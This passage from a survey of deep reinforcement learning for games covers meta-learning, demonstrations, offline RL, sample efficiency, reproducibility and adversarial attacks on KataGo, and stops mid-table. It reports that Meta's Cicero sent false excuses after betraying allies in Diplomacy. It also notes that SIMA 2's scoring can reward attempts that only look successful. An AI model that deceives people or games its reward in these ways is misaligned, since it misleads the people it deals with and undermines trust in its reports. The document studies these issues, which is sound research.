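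AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, had to work out some of the rules itself. In its version of XLand, two objects may turn into a third when they touch, and the agent isn't told which ones will. It gets several trials at the same task, and its transformer memory lasts from one trial to the next, so it might test combinations in the first trial and go straight to the right pair in the second. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so the improvement comes entirely from memory. On hand-designed tasks it had never seen, AdA adapted within a few trials, at roughly the speed of human players, though it failed to solve some of them. All of these tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as its training.

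### Environments from language models and random networks

People had to write the rules of XLand by hand. Language models can now write new environments as code, including the reward, and judge which would be interesting to learn. Learned simulators such as DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generate an explorable world from a text description, frame by frame. They need no programmed physics, but an agent trained in one may learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes, and something still has to supply the goals and rewards.

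Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, instead uses games with no human meaning. An untrained network with random weights computes the next state from the current one and the agent's action. Half the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a second random network, and the other half is a third network's score for the resulting state. Gaspard selected 16 games from those in which a trained Double DQN agent beat simple fixed patterns of action, and used them to train a learning rule with DiscoRL's method. He then gave the rule to new agents.

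Agents did better with the trained rule than with its untrained version on all 26 test games, which included four unused random games and six designed by people. The table gives average scores on those six and, for comparison, includes the rule Disco103, which DeepMind developed on 103 human-designed environments.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
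| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's rule scored below DQN on all six, and its results varied widely. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored more than 270 and the other two less than 35. The experiment trained only one rule, so it can't show how often the method works, but it does show that experience of random games can improve a learning rule for games that people designed. DeepMind had far more computation for Disco103, so comparing the two is weak evidence about which kind of environment is better.

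### Does open-endedness lead to general agents?

Supporters of *open-ended* training argue that nobody can list in advance all the tasks a general agent should learn. A process that keeps inventing problems could supply them, and solutions to early problems could help agents solve later ones that no direct search would reach. *Enhanced POET* (2020) cites natural evolution, which has kept producing new ways of life, and new problems for other species, for billions of years. The Procgen results partly support the argument, since agents trained on more varied levels relied less on memorisation. AdA's results support it more strongly, because its agents learned a way of exploring that worked on unfamiliar tasks.

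The main objection is that every such system so far has stayed within a space of tasks that its designers defined. POET's walkers met only two-dimensional obstacle courses, and PAIRED's maze designer could only place the agent, the goal and some blocks. XLand's space is far larger, but its tasks still combine a fixed set of objects and relations. An agent can master any number of such variations without learning anything about language or tools, because nothing in the environment requires it.

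Environments written as code weaken this objection, since a program can describe almost any task. But most possible programs make useless environments, so the worthwhile ones have to be selected. Systems that use language models to select them depend on what those models learned from human text. It is still unclear whether such a process would keep producing useful tasks or soon start to repeat itself. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that varied, well-chosen tasks make agents more general within the space those tasks come from.

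## What can agents learn from recorded behaviour?

People have already played most of these games, and an agent can learn from records of their play about rewards that it might never find by chance. The simplest way to use these records is *imitation learning*, which trains a network to predict what the person did in each situation. AlphaGo's first policy network learned this way. But imitation alone doesn't train an agent to play better than the people it copies, and the agent's mistakes can lead it into situations that the records don't cover. Researchers have therefore usually combined recorded play with learning from reward.

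### Demonstrations inside Q-learning

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) is aimed at systems such as data centres, which often lack an accurate simulator and can't tolerate millions of steps of poor control, but often have records of an earlier controller. The algorithm, *DQfD*, trains on demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it begins to act. It then adds its own experience to the same replay buffer, without ever overwriting the demonstrations.

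The loss is a weighted sum of four terms. Two of them are Double DQN's squared error and the same error with a ten-step return, and another keeps the network's weights small. The last is the imitation term,

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\bigl[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\bigr] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. If the demonstrator jumped, and the network values jumping at 5 and waiting at 4.5, the term is (4.5 + 0.8) − 5 = 0.3. It reaches zero once jumping leads by 0.8. The algorithm applies this term only to the demonstrations, so the agent is free to find better actions in its own experience.

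DQfD's demonstrations came from one person, who played 42 Atari games between three and twelve times each, producing 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. Over the first million steps of play, DQfD beat a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the demonstrator's best score in 14 games, while an agent that only imitated the demonstrator did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

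DQfD also set records on 11 games, including scores of 4,740 on Montezuma's Revenge and 40,908 on Private Eye. Demonstrations may not fully account for these records, because Hester and colleagues also changed how rewards were scaled. DQN's clipping makes rewards of 25,000 and 10 in Private Eye equal, whereas the logarithm they used turns them into 10.1 and 2.4. Their comparison agents used the logarithm too, so this doesn't affect the 41 wins.

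Agents given demonstrations in the replay buffer but trained without the imitation term did much worse on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the two games tested.

### Starting from a human position

Recorded play can also help an agent that doesn't imitate it. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) saved 100 game states from a person's play of Montezuma's Revenge and 100 from Private Eye. They started each of their DQN agent's training episodes from a randomly chosen saved state, because some of these states were close enough to a reward for random actions to reach it. They limited episodes to 30 seconds because these games don't penalize standing still, and in longer episodes an idle agent would have filled the replay buffer with useless steps.

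The agent averaged 379 points on Montezuma's Revenge when tested from 100 other human positions, compared with 177 for random play. On Private Eye, it averaged 1,264 points, compared with −41 for random play. The agent learned to collect nearby rewards but not to avoid monsters, since losing a life costs no points. A second agent, which started games normally but drew half of each training batch from 5.5 hours of human play, averaged 218 on Montezuma's Revenge. That agent had less than a third as much training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which use of human play is better.

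Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the idea to self-play. They modified small card games so that a player had to walk across a grid to the right square to make each move, and forfeited if it didn't arrive in time. The recorded players walked correctly but chose their moves at random, so their games contained useful positions but didn't demonstrate good strategy. When the walks took 20 steps in the card game Goofspiel, agents trained by ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, while agents that started from recorded positions kept becoming less exploitable.

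In a game with hidden information, starting self-play from recorded positions can teach the wrong strategy. Suppose half of the recorded poker bets were bluffs. An agent that always starts by facing one of these bets learns to call, even if its current opponent would rarely bluff, because the record fixes the proportion of bluffs. In a game designed to expose the problem, agents that always started from recorded positions ended with an exploitability above 0.7, while agents trained by ordinary self-play came close to zero. Lanier and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by starting half of the episodes normally and labelling each observation with the type of start. They used only computer-generated records, so the method remains untested on human records of a large game.

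### AlphaStar's replays

AlphaStar needed both imitation and reward. Vinyals and colleagues first trained its networks to predict human actions in 971,000 StarCraft II replays from the top 22 percent of players. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised the win rate against the game's "elite" built-in opponent from 87 to 96 percent. Without any training on reward, these agents already ranked above 84 percent of players on the public ladder.

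Reinforcement learning then started from the imitation network, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the imitation policy. The main agents also sometimes received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings, and earned extra reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data one at a time in a smaller setting.

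| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent stayed far below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning without the penalty improved on imitation by only 84 points. The penalty added another 380, enough to win about 90 percent of games against the agent trained without it. So besides a good starting point, the agent needed to stay near human play while it learned. The runs were too short to show what an agent without human data might eventually achieve.

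### From web video to a diamond pickaxe

StarCraft replays include every command, but most recordings of people using computers are videos that don't show which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, recovered the missing actions for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. Their agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. Collecting a log of wood meant holding the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

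The OpenAI team paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse input. The team used 1,962 hours of this data to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring a past action is much easier than predicting the next one. If a menu opens between two frames, the player must have pressed the key for it. The earlier frame alone doesn't show what the player wants to do. The model identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly, and later tests suggested that about 100 hours would have been enough.

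The inverse dynamics model then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, and a network with half a billion weights learned to imitate the labelled play. Training took nine days on 720 graphics cards. The network learned to chop trees and sometimes built a crafting table, which most later tools require, but it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Training it further to imitate videos of the early game improved these skills.

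The last step was reinforcement learning, which used a smaller network with 248 million weights. The goal was to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, and the agent earned a reward for each item on the way. An agent with random initial weights earned almost no reward. The agent pretrained on all the videos learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace but never smelted iron. The agent with extra training on the early game got further. The table gives the share of ten-minute games in which it obtained each item.

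| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The comparison shows how much the videos contributed, since reward alone failed at the first step. It doesn't show that the agent learned as efficiently as people, because the agent practised this one task for more than 20 years of game time. As with AlphaStar, a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy was essential. Without it, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 episodes, when it was still making only crafting tables and simpler items. Baker and colleagues think that while reward was strengthening the early skills, the network forgot later ones, such as making a pickaxe, before it could use them.

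### Why self-play fails with human partners

In StarCraft II and Minecraft, human data mainly helped with exploration. In cooperative games, it can also show agents which conventions people follow. Two agents that learn to drive together can avoid collisions by both keeping left or both keeping right, and both choices earn the same reward. If they settle on the left, they will crash among people who drive on the right. An equilibrium policy is safe in two-player zero-sum games, but it can fail in games where success depends on sharing a convention.

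*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players command the European powers before the First World War, form alliances and reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2021 researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained an agent from scratch on a version in which players cannot exchange messages. They found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, repaired this with a penalty for departing from a policy $\tau$ that imitates people. If $u(a)$ is the value of a move and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

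$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose one move 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the rare move is worth 0.1 more than the common one, the agent plays it about 3 percent of the time. If it is worth 0.9 more, the agent plays it about 99 percent of the time. The agent keeps to human conventions unless another move is worth much more.

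The algorithm uses a range of penalty weights. A strong penalty helps it predict how people will play, and a weak one lets it choose better moves. Self-play with this algorithm produced the agent *Diplodocus*. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

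Diplodocus stayed near human play but still found new strategies. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, recalling that the agent built a navy when playing Germany. Players traditionally rely on an army there, and fleets are little use for defending the country. The plan depended on France not attacking, and most players controlling France didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German fleet. Zijlstra adopted some of the agent's ideas but still considers its full German opening too risky.

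*Cicero* (2022), Meta's agent for the full game of Diplomacy, also negotiates in ordinary language. It combines a similar planning method with a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game.

Cicero's designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. When it planned to betray someone, a filter rejected the honest messages as harmful to the plan, and Cicero sent nothing. According to Zijlstra, it often apologised on the next turn, saying it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. He suspects that people in the training data often said this after a silence. The excuse was false, though it didn't misstate Cicero's plans, and it often kept the alliance going.

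### Learning without acting

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, including rewards, and cannot act until training is over. This suits tasks in which exploration is dangerous or slow, such as medical treatment. Q-learning can use these records because it is off-policy, but its value estimates can be badly wrong for actions that the records don't contain.

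Suppose a state has two actions. Everyone in the records went left, which gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Going right would give 0, but the network's untested estimate for it happens to be 3. With a discount of 0.99, the step leading to this state should have a target of 0.99. Q-learning uses the highest estimate instead, so the target becomes 2.97, and later updates spread the error to earlier states. An ordinary agent would go right, receive nothing and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action. DQfD's imitation term prevents this error during its first phase by keeping the values of other actions below the value of the demonstrator's action.

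*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty that doesn't require good demonstrations:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the bracketed term is log(e¹ + e³) − 1 = 2.13. Reducing it lowers the value of going right and raises the value of going left. The ordinary Q-learning loss keeps the value of going left near 1, because the records contain the reward for that action. Nothing keeps the value of going right from falling, so it drops below the value of going left.

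Kumar and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. Their method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially on records that mixed several kinds of behaviour. However, the agent also undervalues good actions that are missing from the records.

### Asking for a high return

The *Decision Transformer*, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids value estimates altogether. It treats an episode as a sequence, much like a sentence, and learns to predict the next action. Before each state, the sequence gives the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards from that step to the end. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 becomes

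$$(5, s_1, a_1,\; 3, s_2, a_2,\; 3, s_3, a_3).$$

The network trains on good and bad episodes and learns which actions go with which returns. To make it play well, the user enters a high desired return at the start and subtracts each reward from that number as it arrives.

Asking a network for a particular return works poorly when returns depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, and a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a network asked for 10 will gamble and earn 1 on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes grouping episodes by what the agent did, independently of chance, and training on each group's average return. The gamble would then be labelled with a return of 1 and the safe action with 5.

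The Decision Transformer also has trouble combining episodes. If one recorded episode goes from state A to state B and another goes from B to a reward, Q-learning can combine them, because it uses the value of B to update the value of A. The Decision Transformer has no recorded example of getting a high return from A.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Decision Transformer was competitive with conservative Q-learning on simulated robots. On four Atari games, it did better on Breakout and slightly better on Seaquest, but worse on Pong and far worse on Q*bert. They also tried imitating only the best episodes, which often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer on the robot tasks. On Atari, where they used much less data, discarding most of the episodes hurt performance. The Decision Transformer's advantage over imitation may therefore come largely from also learning from mediocre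 play.

### One network for many tasks

Sequence models made it easy to train one network on many games. In 2022 Google researchers trained a *Multi-Game Decision Transformer* on records of DQN agents learning 41 Atari games. It played these games at close to human level overall, and larger networks did better. The researchers then gave it a small amount of data from five other Atari games, and it learned those games better than networks without the earlier training. This is evidence of transfer, though between games with the same kind of screen and controls.

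DeepMind's *Gato*, from the same year, is a single network of 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converts all its inputs and outputs into one kind of sequence and learns by imitation, mostly of expert agents already trained by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the simulated control tasks, and matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games.

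The evidence for transfer was mixed. Earlier training helped Gato learn some new control tasks from a few demonstrations, but it didn't help on the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because Atari games look very different from one another. Gato shows that one network can store many skills, which is a weaker result than showing that it can learn new ones. AdA could work out unfamiliar rules by experimenting, but only within the kind of tasks it was trained on.

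Later game agents start from networks already trained on large amounts of images or text. *NitroGen* (2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, with no reward in its main training. The videos showed the player's controller on screen, so software could read the actions directly. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of a network trained from scratch on the same data from the new game.

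DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) builds on Gemini, a language model that also processes images. The agent takes the screen image as input, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing commercial games, with descriptions written partly by people and partly by Gemini. DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and came much closer to human performance. It also completed some tasks in games it had not trained on, though it still performs poorly on long tasks and its memory covers only a short stretch of play.

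SIMA 2 uses reward differently from AlphaStar and VPT. In a new game, one Gemini model generates tasks and another scores the agent's attempts, and a later version of SIMA 2 trains on the results. The agent can improve without further human recordings or access to the game's score. But what it learns depends on the scoring model, and an attempt that only looks successful on screen can score as highly as a real success.

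## Why is deep reinforcement learning costly and hard to reproduce?

An agent that starts from nothing needs an enormous amount of practice, though recordings and pretrained networks reduce how much it has to learn from reward. DQN used 200 million frames per game, a figure that *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) still calls a widely recognised benchmark. That is 926 hours (38.6 days) of play, compared with about two hours for the human tester. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, calculate that a professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to match the 21 million games AlphaZero played in training. These comparisons somewhat overstate how quickly people learn, because the tester had already spent a lifetime learning about moving objects.

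### Why learning from reward is slow

Each reward gives the agent little information. DQN's clipped reward is 1, 0 or −1, and usually 0. If one step in 100 brings a point, each reward carries about 0.08 bits on average, or about one kilobyte over 100,000 steps. By comparison, a single input image has 7,056 pixels.

It is also hard to tell which action led to the reward. If a move raises the chance of winning a game from 50 to 51 percent, an agent that looked only at final results would need about 20,000 games with the move and 20,000 without it before the difference in win rates reached twice its standard error. A value function reduces the noise in such estimates, but the agent has to learn it from the same rewards.

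Finally, recorded play goes out of date as the policy changes, so reusing it introduces errors. In the game Up 'n Down, Ye and colleagues compared the value targets computed from recorded play with the true values under the final policy. The average error was 0.66 for play recorded a fifth of the way through training and 0.44 for play recorded at the end.

### Two hours of Atari

*Atari 100k* gives an agent about as much practice as the human tester had. The agent makes 100,000 decisions, each lasting four frames, for a total of 111 minutes of play. The benchmark uses 26 games that don't require advanced exploration or a long memory, which excludes Montezuma's Revenge. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark with *SimPLe*, an agent that learns to predict the game's video and trains with PPO on those predictions.

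The table gives human-normalised scores over the 26 games, with DQN's full-length training for comparison.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2020 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2021 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |
| Simulus | 2025 | 165% | – |
| DQN, 500 times as much play | 2015 | 220% | 96% |

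*EfficientZero*, by Ye and colleagues, made three changes to MuZero, which had scored a mean of only 56 percent with so little data. The most important change added a training signal to MuZero's existing targets. EfficientZero encodes the next real screen and trains the model's predicted hidden state to match that encoding, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. Without this change, the mean fell from 194 to 88 percent.

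The other two changes deal with timing and stale data. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to predict the frame on which the point will be lost, so EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps. For older recordings, it uses fewer of the recorded rewards and estimates the remaining value with a new search. Removing either change lowered the mean score to just under 150 percent.

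*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached a similar level without search. BBF gave a descendant of Rainbow a much larger network and updated it eight times per decision, 32 times as often as DQN. A larger network alone made the earlier agent worse. BBF also needed periodic resets of its weights, a penalty on large weights, and an extra prediction task much like EfficientZero's. Its multi-step returns shrink from ten steps to three after each reset, so learning is fast at first and more accurate later.

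Agents such as EfficientZero, BBF and IRIS need less gameplay to learn, but they use more computation on each frame. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero trains on one game in 8.5 hours with four graphics processors (GPUs) and about 512 processor cores. BBF takes ten hours on half a GPU, and IRIS, which learns from gameplay predicted by a transformer, takes a week on half a GPU. At five GPU-hours per run, testing BBF five times on all 26 games takes about 650 GPU-hours.

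*EfficientZero V2* (2024) needs fewer simulations per move than its predecessor and has the highest mean in the table. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the best agent. The leading means from 2025, in *Simulus* and *DyMoDreamer*, are well below it. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several such agents, including Simulus, to predict which parts of the picture will change, which improved them by 10 to 45 percent. Even a 45 percent gain would put Simulus's mean at 239 percent, slightly below EfficientZero V2's.

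Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network together and averaged their Q-values. At two updates per decision, this raised the score (the mean of the middle half of the results) from 84 to 96 percent but took eight times the computation. One network of about the same total size scored only 72 percent and took 14 times the computation. Still, an ensemble may not be the best use of the extra computation, because Schwarzer and colleagues had already passed 100 percent with a single BBF network by making eight updates per decision.

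A high average score can also hide failures in individual games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 Atari games, but it reached less than 5 percent of the human level in Seaquest and about 0.1 percent in Private Eye.

### The same algorithm, different results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO to train a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run. They repeated the training ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the random choices made during training. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value deserves little weight because successive scores within a run are not independent. The gap between the curves is still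 a serious warning, since researchers routinely claimed progress based on five or fewer runs.

*Let's Play Again* (2019) explains that unlucky initial weights or early random actions can lead an agent to a mediocre strategy that it never leaves. Some researchers also ran an algorithm with many random seeds and reported only the best few results, which makes an unreliable algorithm look strong.

Henderson and colleagues found that differences in code had equally large effects. With the same settings, TRPO averaged 1,939 points on the cheetah task with its original code, 834 with another research library and 205 with OpenAI's later version. Giving PPO a larger policy network and changing nothing else lowered its average from 2,201 to −1,180. A researcher who compares a new method with a poor implementation of an old one can therefore report a large improvement that doesn't exist.

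In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from implementation details. Besides using a clipped objective, PPO's code rescaled rewards, normalised observations, lowered the learning rate during training and set the initial weights differently. This doesn't make PPO a worse tool, but it means that the original comparison was wrong to attribute PPO's lead to the clipped objective.

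The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions. To address this, Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), where the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action at each step. They also recommended giving agents the full set of 18 actions, withholding the signal that a life has been lost, and reporting average scores at fixed points in training instead of the best score.

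Researchers have only partly adopted these rules. Atari 100k experiments normally omit sticky actions, and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) follows that convention. BBF's results barely changed when Schwarzer and colleagues turned on sticky actions, so omitting them may do little harm for similar agents. Treating a single game differently is harder to defend. DyMoDreamer makes its policy almost deterministic only in Freeway, because random steps rarely get the player across the road to the first reward.

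Published scores for the same agent still differ. *DyMoDreamer* lists the mean score of STORM, an earlier agent, as 126.7 percent, while *Simulus* lists it as 122.2 percent. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 114.2 percent from rerunning STORM's official code and settings. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is larger than many claimed improvements.

### What five runs can show

Suppose two agents each play one game after five training runs, with these human-normalised scores.

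| Agent | Five runs | Mean | Interquartile mean | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 70, 80, 90, 200 | 100 | 80 | 63 to 163 |
| B | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 | 90 | 82 to 98 |

A has a higher mean than B, but only because of one lucky run. B has the higher interquartile mean, which excludes that run by averaging only the middle three of the five.

The *bootstrap* estimates how much this result depends on luck. It draws five scores at random from A's five, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the new set. One draw might be 60, 60, 70, 90 and 90, which gives 73. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of these means form the interval. A's interval contains the whole of B's, so we can't tell from these runs which agent is better. With so few runs, the interval itself is only approximate.

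Agarwal and colleagues recommended both tools in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They reran published Atari 100k agents many more times than the original papers had and found that some reported rankings were reversed. Many of those papers had compared median scores from a handful of runs, and a median over 26 games depends on only the one or two games in the middle. A single very high score can inflate the mean. EfficientZero scored 1,432 percent on Breakout, which alone contributes 55 percentage points to its mean of 194 percent.

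For a full benchmark, researchers pool the runs from all games before taking the interquartile mean, and they bootstrap by resampling the runs within each game. The result is steadier but ignores the worst quarter of the scores, so an agent can score above 100 percent while failing badly on several games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommended plotting the share of runs that exceed each score.

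Researchers now commonly report intervals, but they still do few runs. In *NASDAQ* (2026), the agent of that name averaged 4,880 points on Battle Zone over five runs, with an interval from 2,484 to 9,086. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) calculates the number of runs beforehand from the size of the difference a researcher hopes to detect. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

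### Networks that stop learning

A network that has trained for a long time often learns new things less well than a fresh one, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills. Loss of plasticity limits how much data an agent can save by updating its network more times per frame.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of image-recognition tasks, each with new categories. Under ordinary training, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a linear model. The researchers also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" while the ground's friction kept changing, and its performance deteriorated over time. In the affected networks, many units had stopped responding to their input, and the weights had grown large.

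A reinforcement-learning agent can have this problem even in a fixed environment, because its own improvement keeps changing the data and the value targets. Early data is especially harmful because agents overfit to it, as Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022. They also found that periodically resetting the last layers of the network improved the final result.

BBF goes further by giving the last layers new random weights and moving the convolutional layers halfway towards random values after every 40,000 updates, or 5,000 decisions. Each reset erases much of the network's skill, but the network can relearn quickly from the experience still in the replay buffer. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF did much worse without resets. They suggest that resets reduce overfitting and help to restore plasticity, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

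Resets suit an agent that has a large replay buffer and can tolerate a period of poor performance. A working robot can't tolerate that, and PPO keeps no replay buffer to relearn from. Dohare and colleagues proposed a less disruptive method, *continual backpropagation*, which keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with newly initialised ones. Networks trained this way kept learning. Penalising large weights also helps.

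Large networks can fail for reasons other than loss of plasticity. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that enlarging only the connection between the convolutional layers and the rest of the network was about as harmful as enlarging the whole network. Part of the problem may therefore be the network's design.

### Have fast simulators solved the problem?

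Many practitioners would reply that the number of frames hardly matters when generating them takes little time and compute. Good evidence supports this where a fast simulator exists, as with the 15-minute training of humanoid walking policies and the self-play in Generals.io. Fast simulation also makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times.

Default methods have also improved, so researchers can now get much better results from the same amount of data. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 10 million Atari frames, with ten runs per game. DQN's mean score was 25 percent and Rainbow's was 108 percent, while DreamerV3, which learns a model and trains its policy on imagined play, reached 374 percent.

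But settings still matter a great deal. In that comparison PPO averaged −9 percent, worse than random play, probably due more to its settings than to the algorithm. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a language model tuned PPO on Q*bert and raised its score from 475 to 5,000 points, mainly by running more copies of the game at once and using a better network. According to its notes, the same settings could give very different results. Like population-based training, this kind of automatic tuning saves researchers time but requires many extra runs.

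Collecting data still takes a long time wherever the environment is slow. Electronic Arts' football game runs at 120 decisions a second. At that speed, DQN's 50 million training decisions would take nearly five days, while the Atari 100k budget would take 14 minutes. A physical robot or a medical trial is slower still, and mistakes there can do real damage. Simulation helps with robots only as far as the simulator matches the hardware.

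The largest projects are also hard to check. AlphaStar's designers tested parts of its league in smaller experiments, but a single full run can't show how much results vary across random seeds.

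## How do trained agents fail, and what risks follow from training on reward?

A high average score can hide three different failures. The agent may have a gap in its skill that ordinary opponents never expose. Its reward may encourage behavior the designer did not want. Or the reward may be correct, but the agent learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. The difference matters because more training can fill a gap in skill but makes an agent better at exploiting a faulty reward.

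### A ring of stones

KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and plays far above professional level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This *adversary* started from random weights and learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary was playing a different program, so its search used KataGo's network to predict them instead.

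The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules of computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary builds a group of stones for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the stones.

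Against KataGo without search, this *cyclic* attack won all 1,048 test games. It won 95.7 percent when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72 percent at ten million simulations. The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This one cycle was enough to defeat a superhuman program, even though the spinning-top picture of games predicts few such cycles among the strongest players. That prediction may still be true of the players self-play normally produces.

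Human experts have learned to win with the attack unaided. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

### Three defences

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games, at first 0.08 percent, started from hand-written positions that contained rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether these networks could also withstand new adversaries. They then tried their own defence, alternating nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. The table shows how often new adversaries won.

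| KataGo's defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
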